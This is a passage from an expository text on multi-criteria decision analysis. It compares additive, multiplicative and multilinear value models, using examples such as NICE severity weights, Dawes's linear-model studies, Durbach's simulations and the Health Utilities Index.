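A real scoring system can give similar results. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessment and Appraisal of Orphan Drugs*, Iskrov, Miteva-Katrandzhieva and Stefanov (2016) surveyed 143 doctors, patient representatives, officials and industry representatives in Bulgaria to build an additive 100-point score for rare-disease drugs. Severity is worth up to 17 points, the disease's social and economic burden 15, health benefits 10 and clinical effectiveness 9. A drug with a statistically significant effect too small to matter to patients would get 2 points for that effect, plus 32 if its disease has full marks for severity and burden. A drug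 that cures a milder disease would get 19 points for its benefits and effectiveness. If the two drugs score the same on everything else, the nearly useless one ranks higher whenever the milder disease gets fewer than 15 of the 32 points for severity and burden.

This dependence arises because severity describes the patients' situation before treatment. It is a reason to care more about whatever benefit a treatment brings, but aiming a treatment at very ill people does not itself create value. Severity should therefore matter when the benefit is one QALY but not when there is no benefit, so it fails even weak independence.

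A sum of logarithms would still give the right order if all gains were positive and nothing else counted, but agencies usually have other criteria. Suppose a committee values having tablets instead of injections at 0.17 weighted QALYs for every disease. It would give up 0.17 QALYs to have tablets for the mild disease, but only 0.1 for the severe one. The trade-off between health gain and convenience therefore depends on severity. If the committee replaces severity and gain with severity-weighted gain, it can add the convenience score to that.

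Marsh and colleagues found that this problem could arise in three of their four country cases. Thailand and Colombia used both severity and effectiveness as criteria, and Ghana used severity and cost-effectiveness. The exception was Indonesia, where a panel in West Java set priorities among HIV programmes. Marsh and colleagues inferred the possible dependence from the lists of criteria and did not test anyone's preferences.

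The consequences also depend on how an agency uses the scores. In Thailand and Ghana, decision makers discussed the results before acting on them, so they could reject a treatment that scored well only because the disease was severe. Colombia instead funded the technologies with the best scores until the budget ran out, and 70 entered the benefits package.

### The multipliers used in England

When criteria are dependent, Marsh and colleagues recommend changing either the form of the model or the criteria. Weighting health gain by severity does both, because it multiplies two old criteria to make a new one. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, uses this approach when it decides which medicines the health service in England must fund. Its committees may multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 if the disease is severe enough.

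NICE measures severity by the future health that patients lose under current treatment. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs they lose compared with people of the same age and sex in the general population. The proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs the general population can expect.

| Weight on QALYs | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.85 | less than 12 |
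| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | at least 0.95 | at least 18 |

If the two measures point to different weights, the higher one applies. A value exactly on a boundary also gets the higher weight.

Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, illustrates the measures with patients aged 20 who can expect to live to 70 at half of full quality of life, which gives them 25 QALYs. Without the disease, they would live to 80 in full health and have 60 QALYs. The absolute shortfall is therefore 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 0.58. Wailoo leaves out discounting to keep the example simple, but NICE discounts future QALYs at 3.5% a year. Discounting reduces the absolute shortfall to about 13 QALYs, which would lower the weight from 1.7 to 1.2.

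The weighted QALYs then enter a simple sum. If NICE is willing to pay k pounds for a QALY, a treatment is worth funding when

k × (severity weight × QALYs gained) − cost

is positive. A treatment that produces no health gain gets no credit for severity.

Before 2022, NICE gave extra weight, around 1.7, to treatments that extended life by at least three months for patients expected to live less than two years. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, explain that NICE chose the new weights and boundaries to keep the average weight about the same and so avoid a change in overall cost. The new weights did not come from a study of how people trade severity against health gain. The average did stay about the same, at 1.116 when they applied the new rules to 464 earlier decisions and 1.125 in 91 decisions made under the new rules.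 Of the 91, 65% had a weight of 1, 24% had 1.2 and 11% had 1.7.

Keeping the average weight constant is not evidence that the weights match anyone's preferences. According to the Office of Health Economics report *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, the public would start giving priority at a much lower level of severity than NICE does, and give more weight to health gains at almost every level. The weights also jump at the severity boundaries. Wailoo and colleagues describe a lung cancer treatment that would probably have earned extra weight under the old rule but got none under the new one, because its proportional shortfall was just below 0.85.

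### How far redefinition can go

Critics can object that merging dimensions only hides the interaction inside a harder judgement. An analyst could always avoid interactions by merging every dimension into one called "overall quality", but the person would then have to compare whole options without help. A merged dimension is useful only if someone can judge it more reliably than they can compare whole options. Engineers can estimate the risk of injury from data on brakes and airbags, but NICE still had to choose a multiplier because no such data can settle how much more a QALY is worth to a very ill patient.

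Merging at least confines the difficult judgement to one place. Once a committee has settled the severity weights, it can decide how much convenience or cost to trade for a weighted QALY without considering severity again. The weights are also public, so people can dispute them, whereas informal adjustments to scores leave them nothing definite to criticise.

This defence assumes that the merged dimension has the right internal form. A single multiplier for each level of severity implies that the extra weight does not depend on how large the gain is or whether it consists of longer life or better health. After a public dialogue on severe disease, NICE received recommendations to study both questions and to check whether the three weights fit public values. The QALY also rests on assumptions. Two of them, named in a consultation draft of NICE's manual, are constant proportional trade-off,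 which means that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health however long that life is, and additive independence between health states. Weighting by severity will not correct either assumption if it is wrong.

A deeper objection is that some dependence lies in the ends themselves. Suppose a parent wants to give the younger of two children a bicycle only if the older one gets one too. Each child's happiness is an end, yet the value of one gift depends on the other. A defender of restructuring would reply that this depends on the parent's reason. If the parent wants to prevent jealousy, then jealousy is the missing dimension, and it can vary separately from the gifts because the children might never find out what the other received. But if the parent would insist on equal treatment even then, the only dimension left to add is equality, which the two gifts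 completely determine, so adding it just restates the interaction, as in the two-day menu example.

Keeney's method can accommodate such cases because he aims to reduce dependence without promising to eliminate it. The stronger claim that almost every failure of independence comes from bad structuring is harder to defend. Fairness and variety are sometimes exceptions, unless the analyst counts every renamed interaction as a successful repair, which makes the claim true by definition.

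Some analysts think full independence is unattainable in health policy, and the usual criteria support their view. The number of patients matters only if the treatment helps them, and strong evidence matters little if it shows that the treatment has no effect. The lack of an alternative also matters mainly when the new treatment works. Merging each of these with health gain would produce something like total expected QALYs, weighted by severity. That may be a good model, but it would combine most of the criteria within one dimension and leave few to add.

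In *Practical Value Models*, Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2007) treat the choice between an additive and a non-additive model as a practical one that depends on the decision, the purpose of the model, the time available and the quality of the judgements people can give. They accept simplifications and approximations where appropriate. On this view, an analyst should remove a dependence that lets a useless drug outrank an effective one, but may leave a small dependence in place if the sum still identifies a good option.

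## The case for a sum as an approximation

An analyst who leaves a dependence in place, as Keeney and von Winterfeldt allow, needs a reason to think that the option with the highest sum will still be a good one. The best-known reason comes from psychologists who studied prediction. Decision analysts later tested the idea on simulated decisions, where they knew which option was best.

### Simple sums as predictors

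In the early 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared people's predictions with those of linear models. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes how he had an assistant choose the models' weights at random, with only their signs fixed. To his surprise, these models did better on average than the people. He published the work with Bernard Corrigan in 1974, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises five comparisons. The figures are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcome, and those for random weights are averages over 10,000 models.

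| Outcome | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
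| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the people every time. They also beat the fitted weights three times, because small samples make fitted weights unreliable.

The first four rows are weak evidence about interactions, since nobody knows the true formula for a student's grades. A correlation of 0.60 might fall short of 1 because of interactions, missing information or luck. These rows show that a simple sum can predict better than unaided judgement, but not whether it can replace a model with interactions.

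The ellipses are more informative because the experimenters, Yntema and Torgerson, made up the values themselves. They scored each ellipse on size (x), eccentricity (y) and greyness (z), and set its value at xy + yz + xz. This formula consists entirely of interactions and violates preferential independence. For example, an ellipse with x = 1 and y = 6 is worth 6 + 7z, and one with x = 3 and y = 3 is worth 9 + 6z. The second is worth more when z = 2, and the first when z = 4. Yet a sum with equal weights correlated 0.97 with the true values.

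### Why a sum can come so close

Dawes argues that linear models work well when the relationship is conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher level on any dimension predicts a higher outcome whatever the other levels are. For preferences, this amounts to weak independence. Dawes and Len Rorer simulated various non-linear formulas with this property and found that linear models fitted them closely.

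The ellipse formula shows why. Suppose the three levels vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and write them as x = ½ + a, y = ½ + b and z = ½ + c. Multiplying out gives

xy + yz + xz = ¾ + (a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ac).

The first bracket is a sum with one term per dimension. It accounts for 12/13 of the variance, so its correlation with the whole formula is 0.96. The interactions in the second bracket are small because each is the product of two deviations from the average, and each deviation is at most ½. A product of positive levels rises whenever either level rises, and a sum can reproduce most of that increase.

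Errors in the weights often matter little too. If x and y are uncorrelated and vary equally, x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed. A third reason applies when the levels are uncertain. Dawes and Mark Gold studied a rule that accepts a case only if it passes a threshold on both of two dimensions. With exact measurements, the boundary of the accepted region has a sharp corner. As measurement error grows, the best boundary becomes a curve and eventually almost a straight line, because a score just above one threshold is no longer good evidence that the case passes it.

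A close approximation also limits how bad the resulting choice can be. Suppose the sum S is within ε of the true value V for every option, and that it ranks option a first when b is really best. Then

V(b) ≤ S(b) + ε ≤ S(a) + ε ≤ V(a) + 2ε.

The person therefore loses at most 2ε. If the best option leads the others by more than that, it also has the highest sum.

*SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) builds two practical methods on this tolerance for error. Both add up the values on each dimension, and usually assume that value rises or falls in a straight line along each one. In SMARTS, the person judges how much each improvement from worst to best is worth relative to the others. In SMARTER, the person only ranks these improvements, and a formula turns the ranks into weights. With three dimensions the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, the average of all the sets of weights that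 fit the ranking. Edwards and Barron estimate that SMARTER performs about 98% as well as SMARTS. Since both methods are additive, this figure measures how much performance is lost by approximating the weights, but not the loss from ignoring interactions.

### Simulated decisions

Measuring that second drawback requires comparing a person's true preferences with what an additive model recommends. In Stewart's (1996) simulation, artificial decision makers had additive preferences over an ideal set of dimensions, but the analyst's model omitted some of these, mixed them together, or was based on inconsistent answers. No option was better than another on every dimension. Additive models recovered the true order well as long as the faults were moderate and the analyst carefully modelled how the value of an improvement depends on the starting level. Shifts in the reference point, the level that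 a person treats as neutral, were among the most serious threats to accuracy.

Durbach (2003), in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, a thesis that Stewart supervised, extended these simulations to uncertain outcomes. Each run had 15 options, seven dimensions and 50 possible futures. The true preferences followed a multiplicative model,

1 + κU = (1 + κw₁u₁) × … × (1 + κw₇u₇),

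where the uᵢ are functions of one dimension each, the wᵢ are weights, and κ sets the strength of all the interactions. Suppose the seven weights are equal and one dimension improves from worst to best. If κ = 1, the improvement adds 2.2 times as much when the other six dimensions are at their best as when they are at their worst. If κ = 8, it adds 97 times as much.

An additive model with the same functions and weights still ranked the truly best option first in 75% of runs, and first or second in 90%. It ranked that option first in 85% of runs with κ = 1 and 65% with κ = 8. The rate was lowest, at 50%, when κ was 8 and people saw most levels as gains. In that case, the best option was outside the top two in 30% of runs.

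Across all these runs, the additive model's first choice had an average true rank of about 1.4, where 1 is best. Durbach also tried a model that largely ignored uncertainty by relying on the most likely future, and its first choice had an average true rank of 4.3. *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995) had already reported simulations in which simpler models barely changed the order given by full utility theory.

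These results do not directly measure the error an additive model makes when preferential independence is violated. A product of positive terms ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, so Durbach's decision makers satisfied preferential independence when outcomes were certain. The additive model went wrong because it added functions that it should have multiplied.

Durbach tested violations of independence separately, using a method from Stewart's earlier work. He took the dimensions in pairs and replaced each with a blend of the two, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. If the true functions are curved, the value of a change in one blend depends on the level of the other. The table shows the average true rank, out of 15, of the option the additive model ranked first. Each row averages over all settings of the other faults, so even the first column is well above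 1.

| Fault in the additive model | Least | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions left out: 0, 1 or 2 | 2.41 | 3.22 | 4.12 |
| Blending of dimensions: 0, 10% or 30% | 3.07 | 3.14 | 3.55 |
| Straight pieces in each function: 4, 2 or 1 | 2.99 | 3.22 | 3.55 |
| Error in the reference level: 0 or 0.1 | 3.08 | – | 3.42 |

Blending dimensions at 10% made almost no difference. Leaving out two dimensions did more than three times as much damage as blending them at 30%, even though the simulation tended to drop less important dimensions. With one dimension missing, the additive model found the best option in fewer than 30% of runs.

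Misjudged functions did about as much harm as the larger violation of independence, but this result depends on the shape of the functions. Durbach used only curves that bend one way below the reference level and the other way above it, so a straight line stays fairly close to them. Stewart used a wider range of shapes and, as Durbach reports, got very poor results with a single straight line. In an earlier simulation, Stewart (1993) also concluded that analysts need to model curvature. An analyst who uses straight lines to save effort may therefore lose more than one who ignores a moderate interaction.

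Wrong weights can also lead to worse choices. In another experiment by Durbach, the average true rank of the additive model's choice was 1.53 with correct weights and 2.90 when each weight could be off by up to 0.1. These errors are large, since the average weight with seven dimensions is only 0.14. Still, the results show that the insensitivity to weights in Dawes's studies does not always extend to choosing one option. In *A comparison of simplified value function approaches for treating uncertainty*, Durbach and Stewart (2012) concluded from simulations that avoiding assessment errors matters more than which simplified model an analyst picks.

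All this supports working on the list of dimensions, the curves and the weights before worrying about mild interactions. However, Durbach's simulated people all satisfied preferential independence on the ideal dimensions. Any dependence came from blending those dimensions, so an analyst could remove it by finding the right ones. His figures therefore do not cover people who violate preferential independence even on the ideal dimensions, such as the parent who wants to give one child a bicycle only if the other gets one too.

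### A good fit and the wrong choice

A sum can fit a person's preferences very well and still pick the wrong option. Suppose a home-buyer scores garden (x), closeness to work (y) and sun (z) from 0 to 10, and values a home at

V = x + y + z + 0.1xz.

The interaction is moderate: a point of garden is worth 1 in a home with no sun and 2 in the sunniest home. If we consider all 1,331 combinations of whole-number scores, the sum that fits best is

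S = 1.5x + y + 1.5z − 2.5,

and its correlation with V is 0.99. Now suppose the buyer has a shortlist of five homes, none of which is at least as good as another on every dimension.

| Home | Garden | Closeness | Sun | Sum S | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 8 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 9 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 6 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| E | 0 | 9 | 3 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

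The sum favours B, which has a large garden in deep shade, but the buyer would prefer A. Choosing B leaves the buyer 2.2 points worse off, the same loss as moving a home far enough from work to lower its score by 2.2 points. Yet even within this shortlist, S and V have a correlation of 0.97, mostly because both models place C, D and E well behind. The choice depends only on A and B. The sum puts B ahead by 1 point, but it scores A 1.2 points too low and B 2 points too high, which is enough to reverse the order. Other additive functions could put A first, but an analyst would have to know already that the buyer prefers A in order to choose them.

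Remus and Jenicke raised a similar objection to Dawes's evidence in 1978, arguing that a correlation is the wrong standard because it ignores how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the better candidates from a group, and that a correlation reflects ranks well. This is a reasonable answer for a university that admits dozens of students, since swapping two applicants near the cut-off changes little. It is less convincing for someone buying one home, because a model can rank nearly every pair of homes correctly and still put the second-best home first.

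A sum is also less accurate on a shortlist than on the full range of options. When one option is at least as good as another on every dimension, any model that rises in each dimension will order the two correctly. Such pairs raise the correlation, but a sensible person drawing up a shortlist has already eliminated the worse option in each. Durbach excluded these dominated options from his simulations because they would have made every method look better than it was.

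Among the options that remain, a high level on one dimension tends to go with a low level on another. Dawes notes that his results on weights hold as long as the dimensions are not negatively correlated. If x and y have correlation r and equal variance, the correlation between x + 2y and 2x + y is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). This is 0.80 when r = 0, 0.50 when r = −0.5, and zero when r = −0.8. When the correlation between dimensions is negative, gains on one largely cancel losses on the other in any sum, so small errors in the weights, or a small interaction, can decide which option comes first.

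An example from Dawes illustrates the strength and the limit of adding. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping an attacker, and opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, and gave the three ratings equal weight. The winner was better than the old bullet in all three respects, and the city adopted it. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other, and that any weights would have picked one of those eight. Any model that rewards better ratings would have preferred the winner to the old bullet, so the improvement did not depend on the sum being accurate. The choice among the eight, however, could have depended on the weights and on any interactions among the ratings.

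A sum that correlates highly with a product can even rank a useless drug above an effective one. If severity and health gain are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the sum that best fits their product is half the severity plus half the gain, minus ¼, and its correlation with the product is 0.93. But this sum gives 0.25 to a useless drug for the most severe disease and only 0.10 to a drug with a gain of 0.4 for a disease of severity 0.3.

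Durbach recommends using the sum to produce a shortlist of two or three options, because the best option was among the sum's top two in 90% of the runs without other faults. This would probably take less work than replacing the additive model. With a shortlist, the home-buyer could compare A and B directly, considering the garden and the sun together.

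## The case for multiplicative and multilinear models

A home-buyer who compares two shortlisted homes directly has to judge garden, sun and distance from work together, without help from a model. The alternative is to include the interaction in the model. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard way to do this in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), using people's choices among gambles to derive formulas that contain products. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979), James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin derived similar formulas from judgements about the size of improvements. Both methods require more information from people than a ranking of options.

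### Independence for gambles

A utility function U gives each outcome a number such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher probability-weighted average of U. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists if the person's choices among gambles meet a few conditions, including completeness and transitivity. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, an outcome that the person finds as good as a 50–50 gamble between those two has utility 0.5. An analyst can choose only the zero point and the unit of U. Replacing a value function with its logarithm doesn't change the ranking of options, but replacing U with its logarithm would change the ranking of gambles.

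A group of dimensions is utility independent if preferences among gambles over that group do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Suppose an operation has an 80% chance of curing a patient's knee pain and a 20% chance of making it severe. If the patient would make the same decision about the operation with good hearing as with poor hearing, and the same is true of every other choice between gambles on pain, then pain is utility independent of hearing. A sure outcome is a gamble with only one possible result, so utility independence implies preferential independence for the same group. The converse is false, because someone can rank sure levels of pain the same way at every level of hearing but take fewer risks with pain when their hearing is poor.

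Additive independence is more demanding because it requires preferences among gambles to depend only on the separate probabilities for each dimension, not on how levels are combined. Two policies from *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) illustrate this requirement. Under the first policy, an old and a young generation are either both rich or both poor, with equal probability. Under the second, one is rich and the other poor, and each is equally likely to be the rich one. Each generation has a 50% chance of wealth under both policies, so additive independence requires indifference between them. But a policymaker who dislikes inequality would prefer the first, and one who wants somebody to be rich for certain would prefer the second.

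### From independence to formulas

Torrance, Furlong and colleagues explain in *Multi-Attribute Preference Functions* that the type of independence determines whether the right function is additive, multiplicative or multilinear. Additive independence gives a sum, U = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ, where each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of dimension i to 1 at the best, and the constants kᵢ add up to 1.

Now suppose only that every single dimension is utility independent of the others. If the other levels stay fixed, U can differ from uᵢ only in its zero point and unit, so it rises in a straight line with uᵢ. A function that is straight in each uᵢ separately must be a sum of single terms and products. With three dimensions, this multilinear model is

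U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

The analyst can find the coefficients from the utilities of outcomes in which each dimension is at its best or worst level. If only dimension 1 is at its best, the utility is k₁. If only dimensions 1 and 2 are at their best, it is k₁ + k₂ + k₁₂, and so on. The seven coefficients add up to 1, the utility of the best outcome.

If every group of dimensions is utility independent, a single constant k governs all the interactions. The coefficient k₁₂ is then k × k₁k₂, the other pairs follow the same pattern, and k₁₂₃ is k² × k₁k₂k₃. This lets us write the model as a product:

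1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ).

Durbach's simulated decision makers followed a formula of this shape, but he set the strength of the interactions himself. Here the best outcome must have a utility of 1, and this determines k. Setting U and every uᵢ to 1 gives

1 + k = (1 + kk₁) × (1 + kk₂) × … × (1 + kkₙ).

For three dimensions with constants of 0.2, the right-hand side is (1 + 0.2k)³, or 1 + 0.6k + 0.12k² + 0.008k³. Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by k leaves

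0.4 = 0.12k + 0.008k²,

which has the positive solution k ≈ 2.81. The negative solution, about −17.8, would make the factors negative. Dividing by k excluded k = 0, which is the right answer only when the constants add up to 1 and the model is additive.

When k is positive, improvements reinforce each other. In this example, bringing one dimension from worst to best adds 0.20 if the other two are at their worst, 0.31 if one of them is at its best, and 0.49 if both are. When the constants add up to more than 1, k is negative and improvements partly replace each other. With three constants of 0.5, k is about −0.76, and the same improvement adds 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19 in those three cases. The policymaker who wants both generations to be rich has a positive k, and the policymaker who wants at least one generation to be rich has a negative k.

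### Trade-offs in the two models

Analysts do not have to test every group of dimensions for utility independence. Keeney showed that, with three or more dimensions, the model must be additive or multiplicative if one dimension is utility independent of the others and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the remaining dimensions.

Under the usual side conditions, preferential independence gives an additive value function V = v₁ + … + vₙ. Utility must rank sure outcomes in the same order as V, so U = φ(V) for some increasing function φ. If a gamble affects only dimension 1 and the other dimensions contribute a fixed total c, the utility of each result is φ(v₁ + c). Utility independence means that changing c can alter only the zero point and unit of this function. The only continuous increasing functions with this property are linear or exponential. Utility is therefore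 additive if φ is linear and multiplicative if φ is exponential, since an exponential turns the sum into a product.

A multiplicative model is an additive model on a curved scale. If its factors are positive, which is guaranteed when each dimension's constant lies strictly between 0 and 1, the sum of their logarithms ranks sure outcomes in the same order as the model does (with the signs reversed if k is negative). The model therefore satisfies preferential independence, so the trade-off between two dimensions never depends on a third.

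The curvature matters for gambles. Suppose a person can have two of the three dimensions at their best and the third at its worst for certain, or take a 60% chance of having all three at their best and a 40% chance of having all three at their worst. The gamble has a utility of 0.60 under both the additive and the multiplicative function. With equal constants, the sure outcome has a utility of 0.67 under the additive function but 0.51 under the multiplicative function with k = 2.81, so only a person with the multiplicative function takes the gamble. Both functions rank sure outcomes with zero, one, two or three dimensions at their best in the same order.

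A multilinear model with three or more dimensions can also represent trade-offs that depend on a third dimension. The home-buyer's formula, x + y + z + 2xz, is an example. If garden (x), closeness (y) and sun (z) each run from 0 to 1 and the buyer's choices among gambles follow the same formula, then

U = 0.2x + 0.2y + 0.2z + 0.4xz.

The three single constants are each 0.2, as in the multiplicative example, but the only interaction is between garden and sun. The multiplicative model has to spread that interaction across all the combinations, with 0.11 for each pair and 0.06 for all three dimensions together. The table compares a home that has half the largest garden and is far from work (x = ½, y = 0) with one that has no garden and is close to work (x = 0, y = 1).

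| Sun | Multiplicative: garden | Multiplicative: close to work | Home-buyer: garden | Home-buyer: close to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| z = 1 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The multiplicative model gives the home close to work a higher score at every level of sun. A different k or different constants might reverse that ranking, but they would reverse it at every level of sun. Adopting the multiplicative model therefore does not solve the problem for an analyst who has found a dependence of this kind.

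The multilinear model assumes that each single dimension is utility independent of the others. This assumption applies to sure outcomes as well as gambles, so the model cannot represent a gourmet whose preference between red and white wine depends on the main course. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With eight dimensions, the multilinear model has 255 coefficients, and the analyst has to find 254 of them to determine the last. The multiplicative model needs only eight constants, which determine k.

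### Judging the size of improvements

Someone choosing between options with known outcomes may find questions about gambles irrelevant. Dyer and Sarin instead assume that people can compare improvements, as the young doctor might compare moves between cities. A value function is measurable if it represents both the order of the options and the order of these improvements. The two orders must be consistent. For example, if a person prefers x to y and y to z, going from z to x must be a bigger improvement than going from z to y.

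A dimension is difference independent if the size of an improvement on it does not depend on the levels of the other dimensions. Weak difference independence requires only that the order of such improvements stay the same, so they may all grow or shrink together. The next table shows which conditions lead to which model. The rows that mention preferential independence require at least three dimensions.

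| Kind of judgement | Condition | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Additive independence | Additive |
| Gambles | Every group is utility independent | Additive or multiplicative |
| Gambles | Every single dimension is utility independent | Multilinear |
| Improvements | Preferential independence, and one dimension is difference independent | Additive |
| Improvements | Preferential independence and weak difference independence | Additive or multiplicative |

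Smith and Dyer show why this matters even when there are no gambles. Their formula for the value of a life is v = q × √l × u(c), where q is quality, l is length in years and u(c) is a positive function of consumption. Preferential independence holds, but difference independence fails, because the same improvement in health adds more value to a longer life. Weak difference independence holds, because a longer life multiplies the value of every improvement in health by the same factor.

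The additive model's midpoint for quality is 0.447, not the 0.6 that gives half the improvement from 0.2 to 1. To find it, the analyst has to ask for the level m at which the person, starting from 50 years, would give up the same number of years, d, to go from 0.2 to m as to go from m to 1. This requires

0.2/m = √((50 − d)/50) = m/1,

so m² = 0.2, which gives m = 0.447 and d = 40. Starting from 45 years, the sacrifice is 36 years, but the midpoint is the same. Smith and Dyer doubt that people can answer such questions reliably, since they have to find two matches at once. They know of only one application of the method, and even there they suspect that people simply judged the size of improvements.

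The easier question can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose consumption is fixed and length runs from 2 to 50 years. (Smith and Dyer start at 0 years, but every life of that length has a value of 0, so preferential independence fails and the logarithm is undefined.) The person finds 2 years at full quality as good as 50 years at quality 0.2, since both have a value of √2, so an analyst would give the two dimensions equal weight. The person's answers about improvements lead to a linear score for quality and a square-root score for length, each from 0 to 1.

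| Life | Quality | Years | True value, q√l | Sum of the two scores, equally weighted | Multiplicative model with the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 18 | 2.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The sum ranks three healthy years above eighteen years at quality 0.6, although the person clearly prefers the longer life. The analyst can correct this by using logarithmic scores in the sum, or by keeping the scores and multiplying. For the second method, the person also has to judge how much of the improvement from the worst life to the best comes from raising one dimension alone. Here the answer is one-sixth for each dimension, so 1 + k = (1 + k/6)², and k = 24. The model is then

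1 + 24V = (1 + 4 × quality score) × (1 + 4 × length score),

which gives the values in the last column. This is a practical argument for the multiplicative model even when an additive one exists, because people can answer the questions it needs.

According to Smith and Dyer, most analysts who build additive models rely on difference independence without saying so. In the US Air Force study with 134 dimensions, teams agreed on whether each function was straight, curved or S-shaped before assessing any points on it. Preferential independence alone is not enough to make that choice meaningful as a judgement about one dimension, because the same preferences can be represented by straight functions when the functions are multiplied and by curved ones when they are added.

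Some theorists reject comparing improvements because no choice reveals how two improvements compare. The economist Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. Smith, who shared these doubts, proposed using money. If the doctor finds $100,000 a year in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, living in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year more to her than living in Ann Arbor. But adding such amounts to any salary assumes that the doctor would pay the same for Los Angeles at every salary, which is difference independence in another form. It also assumes that value rises in a straight line with money. Smith and Dyer conclude that analysts should check difference independence as well as preferential independence.

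### The Health Utilities Index

In *Application of Multi-Attribute Utility Theory to Measure Social Preferences for Health States*, Torrance, Boyle and Horwood (1982) brought Keeney and Raiffa's approach to measuring health. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, one of the approach's best-known products, describes a person's health by vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, giving 972,000 possible states. The index scores perfect health at 1 and death at 0, and researchers use it to calculate QALYs.

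As SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025) gives it, the original Canadian formula is

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371,

where each multiplier b is 1 at the best level of its dimension and smaller at worse levels. Consider someone who has severe pain that prevents most activities and cannot walk at all, but has no other problems. The multipliers are 0.55 for pain and 0.58 for walking, so

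u = 1.371 × 0.55 × 0.58 − 0.371 ≈ 0.07.

The pain alone would give a score of 0.38, a loss of 0.62, and the walking problem alone would give 0.42, a loss of 0.58. Adding the losses would put the combined state at −0.19, well below death. In the multiplicative model, a second problem lowers the score by less than it would on its own.

In *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (2020), Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues built a Japanese version from interviews in five cities. People rated health states on a scale shaped like a thermometer. For some states, they also answered a standard gamble, in which they chose between having that state for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The interviewers varied the gamble's probabilities until the person was indifferent. Noto and colleagues used 774 people's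 answers to build the formula and set aside another 263 people's to check it.

They fitted the formula to losses, because the interviews described states with one dimension at its worst and the others at their best. If D is the total loss, from 0 in perfect health to 1 in the worst state, the formula is

1 + cD = (1 + cc₁d₁) × … × (1 + cc₈d₈).

Here dⱼ is the loss on dimension j alone, and cⱼ is the total loss when only that dimension is at its worst. The eight values range from 0.46 for hearing to 0.63 for cognition and add up to 4.50. An additive model would need them to add up to 1. Solving for c gives −0.998, and converting the result to the scale from death to perfect health gives

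u = 1.003 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.003.

| Health state | Canadian score | Japanese score |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain only | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Unable to walk only | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Both, if the losses are added | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| Worst level on all eight dimensions | −0.36 | −0.002 |

The two versions do not rank severe pain and being unable to walk in the same order. They differ most on the worst state, which Canadians judged much worse than death. Noto and colleagues think this gap probably reflects different attitudes to states worse than death, but say the question needs more research.

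Both versions predicted the answers of people whose responses were not used to fit the formula. The intraclass correlation between predicted and measured scores, which is 1 when they match exactly, was 0.88 over 73 health states in the Canadian study, *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002), and 0.74 over 53 states in Japan. These figures support the formula as a summary of average answers, but they do not show that the people interviewed satisfied utility independence, since individual departures from it can cancel out in an average.

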